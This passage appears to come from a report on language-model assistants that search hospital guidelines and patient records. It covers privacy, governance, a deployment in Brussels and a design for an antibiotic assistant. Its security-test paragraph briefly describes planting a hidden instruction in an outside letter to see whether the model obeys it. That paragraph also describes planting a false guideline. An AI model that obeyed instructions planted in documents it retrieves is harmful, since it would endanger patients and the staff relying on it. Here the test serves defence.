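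Many of these projects searched only published guidelines, which helps explain the neglect of privacy. But 53 of the 70 used proprietary models such as GPT-4, which normally run on another company's computers. A hospital that added patient records to one of these systems would have a privacy problem that the original study did not examine.

Guan and colleagues' review of healthcare chatbots covers 23 applications and 17 papers on protecting privacy. Only five of those papers were about healthcare, and only three of the five measured privacy. In one, experts scored the system's privacy from 1 to 5. Another tested whether the system withheld documents from users who lacked permission to see them. The third measured how well a program spotted identifying details before a question left the user's device. That test doesn't show whether the rest of the system leaked data.

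Guan and colleagues also found little testing in clinics. In their example of why this matters, doctors recommend a biopsy when the estimated risk of cancer reaches 5%. The random noise that protects privacy could move an estimate from 4.8% to 5.3%, reversing the advice. A test that compares the wording of the answers with and without noise might show almost no difference.

Bodea and colleagues rated the maturity of each defence by averaging three shares: the papers that published code, those that tested more than one dataset, and those that discussed running costs. For differential privacy applied to stored documents, five papers gave:

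maturity = (20% + 60% + 0%) / 3 = 27%

Anonymising the documents scored 23%, access control 17%, and running the model locally 13%. These are probably the defences a hospital would consider first. The scores rate the research on retrieval, not the underlying technology. Hospitals have controlled access to records for decades, but few of these papers tested how well that works when a language model does the searching. The review also found very few tests on live systems and no tests of defences used together, although a hospital would normally combine them.

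### What hospitals check

The most detailed US figures concern predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey. The table gives the percentages for hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024.

| Check | At least a few models | All or most models |
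|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

A dedicated committee was responsible for evaluation at 66% of these hospitals, department heads at 60% and IT staff at 41%. More than one group was responsible at 74%. Several groups may catch more errors, but each may assume that another has checked the guideline. The hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited responded. The survey asked about models, so it doesn't show who approves the documents that a retrieval tool searches.

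Generative AI, which includes language models, has spread faster than the rules for using it. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals in the same national survey had it in their record software, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year (Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*). In a March 2026 survey of 355 health professionals, 48% of clinicians used generative AI at work every day, but only 27% said their organisation had published a policy on it (TechTarget's *Survey*). The 27% figure may be too low, because some staff may not know about a policy that exists. Wolters Kluwer, which published the survey, sells clinical reference software.

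In 2025, 70% of finance chiefs reported some process for governing AI, up from 41% a year earlier (Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*). But only 17% of health systems had a mature governance structure and a fully formed strategy (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*).

Money is part of the problem. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market-research firm Black Book, hospitals planned to spend a median of 4.2% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance in 2026 (Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. Eighty percent of the leaders said it was hard to verify vendors' claims without formal governance, so small hospitals may depend most on claims they can't check.

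### A working assistant in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, has an assistant that combines almost all the sources discussed so far. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the hospital built it into Epic. The assistant searches the patient's record, letters from other healthcare providers in Brussels, the hospital's own procedures and selected parts of PubMed. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations.

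Before the launch, the ethics committee classed the project as a practice study, which didn't need a formal trial protocol. The data protection officer advised on privacy, and the hospital assessed the privacy risks in writing. Physicians from several specialties tried the tool in a test environment and suggested which parts of PubMed to include. The hospital's medical leadership then made the final decision.

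The hospital's own guidelines were a weak point. Most were complex PDF and Word files in French, and the system did not extract their tables and images. The developers did little to improve this because they considered the collection incomplete and of secondary importance. That may be reasonable for a tool that mainly summarises charts, but antibiotic guidelines often list drugs and doses in tables, so the same set-up could miss the information a doctor needs.

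Monitoring was difficult too. During the pilot, physicians rated only 47 of 815 eligible answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. They reported one invented statement, that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient. The attending physician confirmed this was true, but nobody had written it in the record. Another answer was rated positively even though the accompanying comment said the assistant had misreported an operation. So a hospital can't assume an answer was right because nobody complained, or even because somebody approved it. Ratings became rarer after the wider launch, and Griot and colleagues recommend adding automated monitoring.

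Before it updates the model, the hospital tests the new version on medical exam questions and a set of internal tasks. Selected physicians then use it with real cases before everyone else gets it. This is more careful than just accepting a vendor's update, but exam questions mostly test general medical knowledge and wouldn't reveal that a local guideline was missing from the database.

The study measured adoption, not clinical outcomes or time saved. A later review of 17 studies, *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), suggests that good adoption figures aren't enough. It found that generative AI in hospitals could produce work of good average quality while still making consequential errors and leaving staff with a lot of checking.

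### Guidance for hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit standards organisation, published non-binding joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

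CHAI followed this in May 2026 with more detailed playbooks on eight areas, including data management and dealings with vendors. More than 150 people who work on health AI contributed, according to CHAI (2026). CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, advises its members to start by listing the AI tools already in use, drafting a policy on acceptable use and making someone responsible for it.

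The Joint Commission now offers a voluntary certification based on similar principles. It certifies a hospital's governance, not individual products (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). A certified hospital could still use a tool that performs badly on the hospital's own guidelines.

*Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing* (Tu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recommends version control and scheduled updates for the sources a tool retrieves. In its example, a tool retrieves a 2014 guideline on pressure injuries. The nurse follows the guideline by turning the patient every two hours and misses early signs of a deeper injury. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, advises hospitals to approve each model update only if it meets criteria set in advance, and to keep the ability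 to reverse it.

This advice draws on experience and is mostly sensible, but none of these documents shows that hospitals following it have fewer errors or leaks.

### An assessment of an antibiotic assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads its antibiotic guidelines and patients' records. A doctor might ask which antibiotic to give a 74-year-old with pneumonia, a penicillin allergy and poor kidney function. The answer depends on the guideline, on which drugs the local bacteria resist, and on facts about the patient. The example is invented, but each step below addresses a risk described earlier.

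The hospital starts by listing the sources. Each source needs a named person responsible for it and permission for this particular use.

| Source | Permission | Owner | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital antibiotic guideline | Hospital's own text, but check borrowed tables | Lead infection pharmacist | 1 March 2027 |
| Local resistance figures | Hospital laboratory's own data | Head of microbiology | Every January |
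| National guideline | Publisher's licence or written permission | Lead infection pharmacist | Monthly |
| Kidney-dosing reference | Contract that expressly covers AI use | Chief pharmacist | Before the contract ends |
| Patient record | Privacy rules for care, plus any vendor contract | Chief medical information officer | Live connection, tested weekly |

A review date is different from an end date. If the microbiologists change the first-choice drug in May, the pharmacist should enter an end date for the old advice that day, without waiting for the review in March. In experiments, large models used explicit end dates well, but the hospital doesn't need to rely on that, because ordinary software can exclude the old passage from every search after the end date.

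It is harder to decide what to do with a guideline that has passed its review date without being reviewed. Removing it would leave doctors without local advice, but keeping it unchanged would hide the missed review. A reasonable compromise is to show a warning for 30 days, then replace the assistant's summary with a link to the document.

Retraction checks are simpler. Each week, software can check the public list of retractions for every article in the database and every trial the guideline cites. If any have been retracted, it alerts the pharmacist, who decides whether the recommendation still has enough support.

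### Access and logs

The assistant should open only the records that the doctor may already open. In Brussels, the record software issues a temporary digital pass each time someone starts the assistant. The pass covers the selected patient and takes account of the user's role, so the assistant can't search the rest of the hospital's records. MediRAG, a research system that Guan and colleagues describe, first checks which hospital databases a user may search, then filters the retrieved documents. It refuses access unless a rule allows it.

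Both designs inherit the hospital's existing permissions. If every doctor can open almost every chart, so can an assistant working for any of them. The hospital may have to tighten those permissions first, which could be more work than installing the assistant.

The log should record the user, patient, time, model version, and the version of each document used. The hospital could keep the text of the answers for a shorter period, perhaps 90 days. It should make the same decision about the conversation history that users see.

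### Tests before launch

The pharmacists write 150 questions and agree on the answers. One hundred are ordinary, 25 involve a patient whose allergy or kidney problem changes the answer, and 25 can't be answered from the sources. The pharmacists also set the pass mark in advance, as IHI's *AI Governance* recommends. For example, the hospital might refuse to launch the assistant if it misses a single serious allergy.

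Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. When no answer fails, a common approximation for the highest plausible failure rate (at 95% confidence) is:

highest plausible rate = 3 / number of questions = 3 / 150 = 2%

If doctors ask 1,000 questions a month, that would still allow 20 wrong answers. For the 25 allergy and kidney questions alone, the limit is about 12%, so the hospital should write more test questions of the kinds where an error would do the most harm. It should also ask each question several times, since experiments found that models can answer the same question differently. It should repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or an important source changes.

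For the security test, a tester signs in as a nurse from another ward and asks for a patient record that the nurse isn't allowed to see. The tester also inspects the messages between the browser and the server, where researchers found the patient chatbot's worst flaws, and uses an ordinary staff account to try to add a false but harmless guideline. If the assistant reads letters from other hospitals, the tester should hide an instruction in one and see whether the model follows it.

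Membership inference can wait, since the users can already open the records of the patients they treat.

### Withdrawing a bad source

Suppose a pharmacist discovers that a hospital guideline has for 12 days listed the wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The hospital immediately blocks the guideline from searches, clears any stored answers, and asks a test question to confirm that the wrong dose no longer appears. It then uses the log to find everyone who received an answer based on the guideline.

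At 1,000 questions a month, the assistant has answered about 400 questions in 12 days. If one in 20 was about gentamicin, staff could trace the roughly 20 answers in a morning. Without the log, they would have to check every patient who received the drug. The pharmacist corrects the page and a colleague approves it. The assistant can use the page again after passing the relevant test questions.

The table compares the controls. The costs are rough judgements, and the last column refers to use with real staff or patients.

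| Control | Main risk it reduces | Cost | Tested in a working clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of sources | Forgotten or unapproved documents | A few days, then upkeep | No known test |
| Permission check | Copyright and contract claims | Legal advice, perhaps licence fees | No known test |
| Owner and end date | Outdated advice | A few hours per source each year | No known test; laboratory results support end dates |
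| Retraction check | Reliance on retracted papers | Low once automated | No known test |
| Access tied to user's rights | Leaks of other patients' data | Work on the record software | In use in Brussels, effect on leaks not measured |
| Logging | Errors and misuse that nobody can trace | Storage, plus another sensitive collection | In use in Brussels, effect not measured |
| Test questions | Wrong or incomplete answers | Several days of pharmacists' time | Brussels tests model updates, effect on patients not measured |
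| Security test | Leaks and planted documents | An outside tester or trained staff | Yes, it found serious flaws in one public chatbot |
| Withdrawal plan | Repeated harm from one bad source | One rehearsal a year | No known test |

A small hospital that can't afford every control should probably start by assigning owners and end dates, restricting access, and using test questions. These controls address likely failures and need little special technology if the record software already supports them.

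### Local or cloud hosting

With local hosting, the model runs on the hospital's own computers, so patient data needn't leave the building and the hospital decides when to change the model. Guan and colleagues describe a Llama model that answered radiology questions locally in an average of 2.58 seconds, faster than the cloud models they compared it with. But that system used an OpenAI model to create its embeddings, so the privacy benefit depends on where every part of the system runs, including the search.

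The Brussels hospital spent $400,000 on its server. Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could run on hardware that costs less than $50,000 and still perform comparably on many retrieval and summary tasks. Spread over five years and 1,028 users, the hardware would cost:

$400,000 / (5 × 1,028) = about $78 per user per year

$50,000 / (5 × 1,028) = about $10 per user per year

These figures leave out electricity and, more importantly, staff. The Brussels server also supports other projects, so only part of its cost is for the assistant.

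A cloud service saves the hospital from buying hardware and gives it access to stronger models. A large provider may also fix security flaws sooner than a hospital with two IT employees. Fixing them quickly has become more important as AI has gotten better at finding them. CHAI said the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had "fundamentally changed" the threat to healthcare, and it plans to publish security playbooks by the end of 2026 (Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). But the hospital has to trust the provider with patient data, and the provider may change or retire the model.

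For the antibiotic assistant, local hosting makes sense at a large hospital with its own security staff. A small hospital is probably safer with a cloud service under a suitable contract than with a local server that nobody updates. A hospital can also combine the two. The Brussels hospital keeps patient data on its own network and the search index for its procedures in Microsoft's cloud. A hospital that does this must make sure that searches sent to the cloud don't contain patient details.

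### A small or a broad collection

One pharmacist can read and correct an entire 40-page antibiotic guideline, but PubMed is too large for anyone to check this way. Permissions, end dates and withdrawals are also manageable in a small collection. Hospitals can also leave out articles from other countries that recommend antibiotics local bacteria resist, which a search of a larger database may rank highly.

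A broad collection is better for unusual cases, such as an infection caught abroad. It may also show that the local guideline is out of date. Experiments with restricted collections have had mixed results.

The antibiotic assistant should therefore search the approved local sources first. If they don't cover the question, it should tell the doctor that it found no local advice instead of answering from the model's training. Amugongo and colleagues describe a system by Quidwai and Lagana that does something similar when no passage is close enough to the question. The doctor could then search the wider literature, with those results clearly labelled as outside the hospital's guideline. This takes an extra click, but it prevents a journal article from looking like local policy.

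### Automatic or selected record access

An assistant can read the patient's chart automatically, or the doctor can choose what it reads. Automatic access saves time and protects against forgetfulness. A doctor who types a quick question about pneumonia may forget to mention the patient's penicillin allergy, or may not know about it.

Letting doctors select which parts of a patient's record the model receives exposes less of the patient's history and makes it clearer what the answer is based on. But busy doctors may select too little. They may also select everything to save time, which removes the privacy benefit.

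The Brussels assistant combines the two. It always receives the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations, with a date for each clinical entry. It can also read up to 20 notes and reports from the hospital's own records, within a limit of 50,000 characters. Doctors can switch some sources on or off. Even so, omissions were the most common specific complaint in the pilot, partly because the assistant couldn't read pathology reports. When access is automatic, a doctor may wrongly assume that the assistant has read the whole chart.

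The Brussels list of facts that are always included has no laboratory results, so the model might see a recent kidney test only if a note mentioned it. The antibiotic assistant should automatically read allergies, weight, pregnancy status, current medicines, kidney function and recent cultures (tests that identify the bacteria). Doctors could add notes when needed, but psychiatric notes and other sensitive documents would stay out unless someone selected them. The assistant should show the facts behind each answer, with their dates, so the doctor can see if the latest kidney test is from last year.
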